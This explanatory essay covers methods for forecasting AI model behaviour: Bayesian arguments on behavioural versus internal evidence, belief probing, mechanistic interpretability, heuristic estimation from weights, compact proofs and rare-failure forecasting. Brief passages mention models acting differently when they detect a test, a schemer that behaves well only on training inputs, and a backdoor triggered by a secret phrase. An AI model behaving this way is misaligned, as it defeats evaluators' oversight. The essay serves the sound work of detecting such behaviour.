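On a stricter view, behaviour is evidence of an ability only if we have a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in the work of several critics of AI. For instance, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think that a system cannot understand language unless its words are connected to things in the world, no matter how fluent its text is. The rule is meant to counter the human tendency to attribute minds to things too readily.

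Let H be the hypothesis that a model has the ability, E the event that it passes a behavioural test, and A the claim that it has the relevant theoretical feature, such as words connected to things. The symbol ¬ means "not". Rushing writes the rule as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). If we know nothing about the feature, a pass changes nothing.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the feature is present, a pass supports the ability.
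3. P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A). If the feature is absent, a failure counts against the ability.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). After a pass, learning that the feature is present supports the ability.

Condition 1 implies that the credence in H is the same after a pass as after a failure. Each of these credences is an average over the presence and absence of the feature. For a pass,

P(H | E) = P(H | E, A) × P(A | E) + P(H | E, ¬A) × P(¬A | E)

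and the formula for a failure has ¬E in place of E. By condition 2, H is more probable after a pass than after a failure if the feature is present. By condition 3, the same holds if the feature is absent. Both numbers that go into the average are therefore higher after a pass. The two averages can be equal only if a pass also moves weight towards the lower number, which by condition 4 is the one for an absent feature. It follows that

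P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E)

so failing the test supports the presence of the feature. The following invented figures satisfy all four conditions if passing and failing are equally probable:

| Result | Credence in the ability if the feature is present | Credence in the ability if it is absent | Credence in the feature | Overall credence in the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
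| Failure | 60% | 10% | 60% | 40% |

As Rushing points out, a rubbish bin's failure to answer our questions would then be a reason to think it has the feature. People who follow the rule presumably believe that the feature helps to produce the ability, which produces the behaviour, so a pass should make both the feature and the ability more probable. The rule instead treats the behaviour and the ability as independent causes, either of which is enough to produce the feature. On that model, the behaviour is no evidence about the ability until we know whether the feature is present.

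Rushing argues that giving up condition 2, 3 or 4 would be absurd in other ways, and therefore rejects condition 1. Someone who thinks the ability is impossible without the feature would reject condition 3, because a failure cannot lower a probability of zero. But the odd consequence still follows from the other conditions as long as the ability has some chance of being present.

### If behaviour counted for very little

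A more moderate rule allows behaviour to count slightly. Rushing finds it in the work of Ellie Pavlick, who thinks that a language model's successes and failures tell us little about how well it can serve as a model of human language until we know the mechanisms behind them. He writes the rule as P(H | E) − P(H) = ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. By the rules of probability,

P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E) = ε / P(¬E)

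Suppose ε is 0.001. If the model has a 50% chance of failing, the credences after a pass and after a failure differ by only 0.002. Rushing argues that this is so close to condition 1 that the odd consequence will usually return. For the credences to differ by 0.1, the chance of failure would have to be 1%. We would then have to be almost certain of the behaviour in advance, which he thinks makes sophisticated behaviour implausibly common.

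This dilemma seems weaker than the result about the strict rule. Many kinds of behaviour that once looked sophisticated, such as writing a passable poem, are common among language models, so a 99% chance of passing may be accurate. Also, ε can be small because the prior is low, even if the behaviour is fairly informative. Suppose our credence in the feature is 2%, and the ability has a probability of 50% with the feature and 0.1% without it. A model passes 90% of the time with the ability and 50% of the time without it. A pass then raises our credence in the ability from 1.1% to 2.0%, a gain of less than one percentage point. Our credence in the feature rises from 2% to 2.8% after a pass and falls to 1.2% after a failure. These figures satisfy conditions 2, 3 and 4 without the odd consequence. Rushing allows for such cases but expects most to be different.

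A sceptic with these credences could not dismiss behaviour for long if the passes were independent. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, so ten would multiply the odds by about 357 and raise the credence in the ability to about 80%. But the passes may not be independent, because a single shortcut could produce all ten.

Rushing's result therefore rules out giving behaviour no weight, but it does not refute the claim that internal evidence deserves more. He proposes the usual averaging over candidate mechanisms, with their probabilities revised when the behaviour is surprising. If a language model deceived people in ways that our leading theories of cognition rule out for its architecture, we should lose confidence in those theories. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro similarly asks anyone who dismisses a model's performance as imitation to specify in advance a result that would change their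 mind, and that they would also accept from a person or an animal. Gilestro treats behavioural and mechanistic evidence as jointly relevant.

### Belief, acceptance and changes of context

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a language model often start with a list of criteria for a belief. One list requires an internal state that is usually accurate, is consistent with the model's other states, occurs across subjects and influences the output. The researchers train a probe on the model's activations for true and false sentences, and if the probe sorts new sentences correctly, they infer that the model represents truth. Some early probes failed on sentences containing a negation, but later ones generalised better.

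Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that present probing methods are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, but that a better probe would not solve the main problem. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a barrister may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. But both guide what a system does, can occur across subjects and have to fit together to some degree.

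If a probe is equally likely to succeed whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it, its success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish the two. An evaluator could distinguish them by changing the stakes. Suppose a model relies on a patient's record when drafting a letter, and the evaluator then asks it to recommend a dangerous dose. The model might still rely on the record with probability 0.9 if it believes the record and 0.4 if it merely accepts it. Continued reliance would then favour belief by a ratio of 2.25. The distinction matters for forecasts because two models with the same probe reading could behave differently when the stakes rise.

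Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet represents a planned last word in advance, but that an alternative word also influences what it writes. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan the way a person would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan in a way that keeps a fallback available. The finding fits both readings, and they think we could choose between them only by looking more widely at how the system behaves.

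They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other when they meet. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, the scientists realised that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they used narrow signals in the laboratory, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

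These cases give good reason to vary the conditions of a study, but researchers can read a model's activations while they change the stakes or the evidence. An internal state that changed when only the stakes did would be internal evidence of acceptance. The objection is therefore strongest against probes trained on one narrow set of sentences. Friedman and Duede accept that internal research is worthwhile, but deny that it contributes the most. Behavioural studies can also mislead, because a model may act differently when it detects a test.

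### Predicting choices from an inferred belief

A belief inferred only from a model's answers can predict many of its choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked three questions about the probability of the unknown fact and thirteen about what to do, such as whether to order a test or take a bet.

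They then represented each model's belief about each case by a single number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log odds of answering yes = α + β × log odds of z

where α and β depend on the question and the model. Together they set a threshold of belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and β sets how sharply the answers change around it. With a threshold of one third and a β of 4, a belief of 50% gives a 94% chance of yes, and a belief of 20% gives a 6% chance.

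Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers to a new case and used it to predict the model's other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second number to represent belief did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions remained accurate in areas and for types of question not used in the fitting. Asking one of these models directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all its other answers combined.

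Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as bets, as costs of error and as probability thresholds. Weaker models often changed their decisions with the presentation, but the strongest model hardly did. At least in these tasks, sensitivity to presentation seems to decrease as models improve. Since that sensitivity is one of the auxiliary factors that make behaviour hard to interpret, the result weakens one premise of the argument for internals.

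The study also bears on the distinction between belief and acceptance, because it varied the stakes: missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm in some questions and 19 times as bad in others. A single number still predicted the decisions well, which is some evidence against a state that shifts with the stakes, although the fitted thresholds could have hidden a regular shift.

Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. In the two models they checked, they also found that roughly half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case depended on the reasoning it had just written. A belief inferred from one run is therefore a less reliable guide to the next. The method also does not identify an algorithm, so two models with the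 same z may still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

### From a finding to a mechanism

Internal evidence has a large advantage over behavioural evidence only if it can show which algorithm a network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several gaps between finding something inside a network and knowing the network's mechanism. A network may contain information that it doesn't use, and researchers may know that a part affects the output without knowing what the part does. Each gap brings the finding's likelihoods under rival hypotheses closer together.

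The networks that classified strings of parentheses are an example. Suppose a network reads a string from left to right and keeps a running count, adding one for each opening parenthesis and subtracting one for each closing parenthesis. If it checks only for equal numbers of each, the count must end at zero. If it checks for proper nesting, the count must also never fall below zero. The probabilities below are invented.

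| Finding | Probability if it checks nesting | Probability if it checks equal numbers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the running count | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Erasing the count makes the network less accurate | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Making the count negative partway through, but zero at the end, causes the network to reject the string | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |

Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical properties they don't need for their task, and evidence that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much a model depends on the information. Erasing the count shows that the network uses it, but the network would use it under either rule. Only the last experiment tests what the network uses the count for, and its ratio is high because the two rules predict different results for the chosen intervention. Hu and colleagues similarly advise researchers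 to say what operation they think a part performs, then work out which effects should and should not follow.

An intervention can also mislead because, after researchers remove some parts of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. In the earlier example, researchers switched off a component that rule B would need and saw no change, a result with a probability of 0.8 under rule A and 0.2 under rule B. Suppose other parts would hide the damage in half of the cases where a network following rule B would otherwise have changed its outputs. The probability of seeing no change under rule B then rises to 0.6, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.33. As a result, the expected failure rate on new inputs rises from 13.6% to about 27%.

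Silencing the parts in different combinations can reveal such backups. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to briefly remember a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore the other.

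The choice of method can also weaken the evidence from patching, because results can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the effect. Suppose a method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if a hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 8. If researchers try five such methods with independent errors and we learn only that at least one gave a positive result, the ratio falls to about 2.4.

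Finally, even if researchers correctly identify a mechanism on familiar inputs, it may not operate on unfamiliar ones. In the original example of the two rules, a 20% chance that new inputs trigger some other process that fails 60% of the time would raise the expected failure rate from 13.6% to about 23%. Hu and colleagues recommend testing what stays the same across conditions. In some language models, the general algorithm remained fairly stable during training while the parts that carried it out changed, so a description of the algorithm may support a forecast better than a list of parts.

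### Criteria for explanations of networks

An explanation can reproduce every output of a network and still describe the wrong process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the activations at each layer. Two explanations that match the network's outputs on the same tests may therefore differ greatly in explanatory faithfulness.

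Some researchers count something as a valid mechanistic explanation if it is about the network itself, refers to real things inside it, gives an unbroken chain of causes and makes predictions that could turn out false. They also hold that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. For example, copying the activations for "plural" into a sentence with a singular subject should make the model more likely to choose a plural verb.

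More than one explanation can appear to meet such standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that two research teams produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. They propose choosing between explanations by a list of virtues, including the Bayesian ones from Wojtowicz and DeDeo. Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define this as being at a local maximum of

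log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

so that no small change improves the balance between fit and complexity. If we measure complexity in bits, use logarithms to base 2 and halve the prior for each extra bit, this score is the logarithm of the posterior plus a constant. It then adds nothing to Bayes' theorem. Being at a local maximum is also a weak requirement, since two incompatible explanations can each be better than all their close variants.

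Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's fruitfulness as the probability it gives to data that were unavailable when it was devised. This seems the most useful explanatory virtue for a forecaster. An explanation that merely summarises known outputs will often do badly on it, while one that identifies the correct mechanism should do better, provided the mechanism still operates in the new conditions.

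Even an explanation that met all these criteria would cover only the network. People mostly use networks as parts of larger AI systems, in which other software selects among the network's outputs and may give it tools or combine it with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that explaining the network may not be enough to understand such a system. Forecasting the system's behaviour would also require knowing how the other software works or having behavioural evidence about the whole system.

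## Estimating behaviour by calculation from the weights

A network's weights and the distribution of its inputs together determine how often it gives each output. An ideal Bayesian who knew both would know the failure rate without running any tests, and no explanation of the network could change their estimate. In the example of the two rules, their credence in rule A would have been 0 or 1 from the start. An evaluator who has the weights and still assigns rule A a probability of 50% is uncertain only because they don't know the result of a calculation.

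Nobody can fully calculate a large network's behaviour from its weights. Interpretation gives a limited reasoner part of the answer, so it is more like working through a long sum than making an observation. However, an outsider who has never had the weights learns something new about the world from a report on them. Calculation also cannot show which inputs people will send.

### Logical omniscience

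The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so following them perfectly would take the logical omniscience that Roche and Sober assumed in their reply about Mercury's orbit. Real people don't have it. For example, someone might estimate the chance that 2^61 − 1 is prime from the fact that about one in 42 whole numbers of that size is prime. The number is odd, which doubles the chance to about 5%. A computer can then show almost at once that it is prime, which raises the credence to nearly 100%, although the rules required 100% all along. The 5% was still a sensible estimate, because someone who bet on that estimate for many odd numbers of that size would roughly break even.

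Daniel Garber proposed a way to fit such discoveries into Bayes' theorem in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). Let T be the claim that hypothesis H entails evidence E. Garber treats T as a sentence in its own right, which a person may be unsure about, and requires only that

P(H & T & E) = P(H & T)

so that anyone who accepts both H and T also accepts E. The person must still know the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Garber proved that credences between 0 and 1 in claims like T can be consistent with these requirements.

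Suppose a physicist in 1915 gives Einstein's theory a credence of 20%. They think the theory has a 50% chance of yielding Mercury's known orbit if it is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. When they work out that it does yield the orbit, their credence in the theory rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56

or 56%. Garber's requirement does not supply the 50% and the 10%, though. The physicist was already certain of the orbit, so any figures would have satisfied it. Garber showed that a logical discovery can support a hypothesis, but not that it must.

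The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 for switching off rule B's component have the same status when the evaluator already holds the weights. They are estimates of how often such a study would give that result in networks that follow each rule, made by an evaluator who cannot work out which rule these weights follow. The evaluator can update on the result in the usual way, but must take the likelihoods from how the method has performed on other networks.

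### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

An evaluator can avoid the calculation by sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and counting. Suppose 10,000 random inputs produce no failures. If the evaluator began by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the expected rate is now

1 / (10,000 + 2) ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that means about 10,000 failures. The evaluator's credence that the true rate is below 1 in 100 million should be only about 0.01%.

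This result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a second evaluator starts with a credence of 50% that the network never fails, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After the same 10,000 tests, this evaluator should expect about one failure in 100 million uses. It would take a great many more tests to settle which evaluator is right. The second evaluator needs a reason to think that the network might never fail, presumably one based on how the network works.

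### A calculation for one neuron, then three

For very small networks, calculation is clearly better than sampling. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the input X follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean output is

E[max(X, 0)] = 1 / √(2π) = 0.399

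where E stands for the average over inputs. The output has a standard deviation of 0.584, so 10,000 samples would estimate this mean with a standard error of 0.584 / 100, or about 0.006. Reducing the error to a tenth of that would take 100 times as many samples.

The difference is larger for rare events. The probability that X exceeds 5 is about 3 in 10 million, which a standard function gives directly. A set of 10,000 samples has only a 0.3% chance of including even one such input. Estimating the probability to within about 10% by sampling would take roughly 350 million samples.

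With more units, we soon lack exact formulas and have to approximate. Suppose two ReLUs have independent standard normal inputs, and a third ReLU receives the first output minus the second. The difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.826. If we treat it as normally distributed, the third unit's mean output is 0.826 × 0.399, or 0.329. The exact answer is 0.282. The approximation is 17% too high because the difference isn't normal. For example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative.

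Width reduces this error. If the last unit instead added up 256 independent ReLU outputs, half with a weight of +1 and half with −1, the sum would be very close to normal and the same approximation would be only about 0.04% too high. In a real network, units in later layers share inputs, so they are not independent. A good method therefore has to track how they vary together.

### The presumption of independence

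Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a general approach to such problems in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). When we know of no connection between two quantities, we provisionally treat them as independent:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A new argument can move this estimate up or down, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn. For example, suppose we want to estimate the expected product of the outputs of two ReLUs with standard normal inputs. If we assume the inputs are independent, the estimate is 0.399 × 0.399, or 0.159. If someone then points out that the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.304.

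The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group that Christiano founded, describes a use for such estimates in *Competing with sampling* (2025). They could help train an AI model against a detector that marks outputs as catastrophic. The training has to reduce the probability of a catastrophic output, but random sampling can't measure that probability if it is tiny. Suppose the detector responds only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the structure of the model that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas finding the combination by sampling would take about 10^18.

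The danger is a connection that nobody has noticed. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6. An evaluator with 99% credence in independence and 1% in this alternative should estimate

0.99 × 10^−18 + 0.01 × 10^−6 ≈ 10^−8

which is ten billion times higher than the estimate for independent conditions. Such small estimates are useful only to someone who is extremely sure of the structure behind them.

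### The matching sampling principle

The centre's researchers turned these ideas into a conjecture that they call the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it claims that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, such that the estimator, when given the explanation,

- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on N random inputs
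- has an average squared error no larger than sampling would have with those N inputs
- is mechanistic.

The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights and just as hard for people to read. Interpretability researchers usually look for a partial account that people can understand, while the Alignment Research Center wants a complete one that an algorithm can use.

An explanation could meet the first two conditions by stating the answer. To prevent this, the full version of the principle requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version is the claim that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

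The argument for the principle is that a network's behaviour must have reasons, and that knowing them should be at least as useful as a random sample. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. If it arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, an explanation can include that fact. If only the first ten bits affect the output, the explanation can include that, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them.

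The principle has no proof, and one of its conditions has no formal definition. The researchers call an estimator "mechanistic" if it deduces the answer from the network's structure rather than generalising from examples. Suppose the only available argument supports an estimate of 0 for the average output, and a mechanistic estimator then finds an output of 1 on all of the hundred inputs it tries. The researchers conclude that it should return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is close to 0 for a large input space, whereas a sampling method would return 1.

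If the hundred inputs were random, an evaluator with a uniform prior should expect an average of about 0.99, and it would be reckless to act on an estimate near 0. The researchers reply that if the output is always 1, there is a short explanation for this, which the estimator needs. But until someone supplies that explanation, no one should adopt the estimator's output as their credence. An evaluator should use both the calculation and the test results.

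### From rare outputs to random networks

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, is an early comparison of such methods. They used small language models with one to four layers and tried to estimate how often random inputs would lead a model to favour a particular next token, or piece of text. They chose tokens so rare that ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing would usually find no examples.

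One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the bias this introduces. If the method draws an input 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, each rare output from that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The other was activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often they would reach the region that produces the rare output. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

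So the better method still ran the model on inputs, although it used the weights to find promising ones. Importance sampling can badly underestimate a failure if it never finds the inputs that cause it. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, but it relies on the fitted distribution being accurate in a region with no data.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) provides a stronger result for calculation. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The task was to estimate each network's average output from its weights, without running it. The networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a normal distribution.

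Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the approximation for three neurons. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
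2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the sums that enter the next layer.
3. Approximate how the ReLUs change these cumulants, keeping only those up to a chosen order.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and read off the mean at the output.

Higher orders take more computation but are more accurate in wide networks. For a network of width n, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where K is the highest order kept. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and up to 256 units per layer, the error followed this pattern at the larger widths. At small widths, adding an order sometimes made the estimate worse.

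Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough accuracy target, their best method needs less time than sampling by a factor of about n. The proof covers a class of smooth activation functions, not ReLUs, but they tested ReLU networks directly. At a width of 256 and equal numbers of arithmetic operations, the results were:

| Hidden layers | Squared error of the best calculations compared with sampling |
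|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than with sampling when the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The calculations use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often took longer to run, because the researchers had not seriously tried to speed them up on actual hardware.

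Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of a rare event, a value in the last layer exceeding a high threshold, in networks with four hidden layers. Their calculation used about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need. Sampling at that budget is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The calculation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, and outperformed the other methods they tried down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

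These impressive results show that someone with the weights can sometimes estimate behaviour with much less computation than testing requires, even with no account of what the network is doing. But random networks are unusual in having learned no rule, so the calculation did not uncover anything like rule A or rule B. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating, provided it can use information about how the weights came about. They admit that this is bold. It would imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

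### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced a public contest prompted by the weakness with depth. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed computing budget, using sampling, calculation or both. The Alignment Research Center expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely, but conceded that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, scores each entry by multiplying its squared error by the share of the budget it uses, with a limit on how much an entry can gain by using less computation.

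In the first phase, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling did better than calculation from the weights. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, describes the published entries in more detail. By one contestant's measurements, the advantage of the organisers' third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. Errors in the estimated means passed from layer to layer without shrinking, and each layer added new ones.

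Many of the leading published entries used calculation to improve on random sampling. In a ReLU network of this type, doubling the input doubles the output, so contestants could average over the input's length by formula and sample only its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048 evenly arranged ones. One team also used cumulants from the early layers to correct its sampled estimate, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

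The survey covers only published methods, and most contestants with high scores published nothing. The two best scores on the public board were far higher than the published methods could explain. The organisers removed both scores in the final rescoring, and the survey found no technical explanation for them.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive, and this seems to have worked. In September 2026, the contestant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a third-order method scored about 5.4 × 10^−9, compared with about 1.2 × 10^−6 for pure sampling, where lower is better. The third-order score is more than 200 times lower, though the comparison rests on one contestant's own measurements. Even with this method, 504aldo ranked only around tenth on the public board.

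The final outcome is still open in early October 2026. AIcrowd will accept entries until 17 October, and the winners will be announced on 15 November, according to one contestant's forum post. The organisers will rank each team's chosen entry on new networks, so the final scores may differ from the public ones. Even a clear win for calculation would partly reflect the change in the networks' shape. Together, the two phases suggest that the better method for random networks depends on their width and depth.

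### Trained networks

Training makes the problem much harder. Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their activations are nearly normal, so the low-order cumulants contain most of the important information. Training can create important high-order patterns, which a method that drops all high-order cumulants will miss. One such pattern could be a unit that responds only when five features occur together, which might be what an evaluator is worried about.

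The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the starting case, since all training begins from random weights. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimate after each small change in training, perhaps by keeping a record of which high-order patterns have become important. In 2025 its researchers reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained, but they had not finished even this case.

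Estimating behaviour from the weights is still difficult even for very small trained networks. The centre's AlgoZoo collection consists of networks trained on simple tasks, each with fewer than 1,500 weights, whereas large language models have billions. One AlgoZoo network has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. Researchers have explained parts of how it does this, but not enough to estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

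Another obstacle is that the calculation needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and people's requests to a language model don't follow one. The open problems Wu and colleagues list include how to handle inputs known only through examples. An evaluator could fit a formula to past requests, but the estimate would then depend on how well the formula describes rare requests, which have the fewest examples.

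Solving these problems could greatly improve safety. The Alignment Research Center thinks good estimates for the most advanced models could reveal a model that behaves well on every training input but would behave badly elsewhere, as Carlsmith's schemer would. Developers might also train models to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that never occurs in the training data. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one random network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

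### Proofs and extrapolation

Formal proof offers more certainty than a heuristic estimate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy, but this takes too long when there are many possible inputs. Understanding the network's mechanism can shorten the proof by showing that large groups of inputs don't need to be checked one by one.

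"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. This offers a way to measure how good an explanation is, by the length of the proof it allows and the tightness of the bound. An explanation that sounds right but doesn't help to prove anything about the network's accuracy has probably left out something important.

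The main difficulty they found was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulate. Suppose an explanation accounts for a network's answer except for 100 leftover terms, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01. The answer will be wrong if these terms add up to 0.5 or more. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1, so it cannot guarantee the answer. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the chance of reaching 0.5 is only about 3 in 10 million. A heuristic estimator would give that small probability. Its estimate would be badly wrong if the signs tended to be the same, whereas the proof would only have failed to give a guarantee.

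A correct proof should make an evaluator almost certain of what it proves. But it may prove only that a network is right at least 60% of the time when the network is actually right 99% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the inputs that the proof covers.

Researchers can also forecast rare failures from behaviour alone. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would elicit some harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities were very low, but the highest ones rose predictably as the number of queries grew. By extending this trend, they predicted behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

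As a simplified example, suppose each query gets a risk score, and a model will produce a harmful answer if the score is above 6. Among 1,000 test queries, 100 score above 2, 10 score above 3 and one scores above 4, so the number falls tenfold with each additional point. If this pattern continues, about 10 queries in a million will score above 6, although no test query scored near 6.

This method works on trained models and needs no theory of their internals, so it currently has a clear practical advantage over cumulant propagation. It also gets more information from each test than counting failures does, because it uses near misses. But it is reliable only if the trend continues and future queries resemble the tested ones. A model that behaves badly only after a secret phrase may show no near misses at all, so the evaluator would get no warning from the trend. The weights determine how the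 model responds to that phrase, and an evaluator who could calculate the response from them would not have to guess the phrase first.

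## Experiments that predict untested behaviour from internals

Nobody can yet calculate the behaviour of a large trained network from its weights, so researchers who want to forecast it usually look for a sign inside the network on familiar inputs, then check whether that sign predicts what happens on new kinds of input. Some try to predict which of one model's answers will be wrong, and others which of many similar networks will follow a particular rule.

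They usually report results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a predictor of correct answers, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

### Predicting wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. They gave it five tasks:

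- picking out the one of two names that a short text does not repeat
- judging whether a price lies between two others
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books.

They then altered the prompts in ways that should not affect a system that does the task properly, such as changing the currency symbol. They chose alterations that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy.

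Huang and colleagues' methods need a hypothesis about how the model does each task. In the names task, a prompt might say that Ann and Bob were at work and that Bob decided to give a book to someone. Earlier research suggested that the model works out whether the unrepeated name, here Ann, came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. To find where the model stores this position, Huang and colleagues copied part of the activations from one prompt's run into another's. An automated search adjusted which part they copied until the second run's answer changed as the hypothesis predicted.

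Counterfactual simulation copies the same part of the activations from a new prompt into runs on prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name in it, each of those runs should output the first name in its own prompt. The score is the share of runs that do so. A low score suggests that the model did not do the task in its usual way, so its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong. Calculating the score does not require knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

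Value probing takes less compute because it does not rerun the model. A classifier is trained to distinguish "first" from "second" using the same part of the activations, and its certainty is the score.

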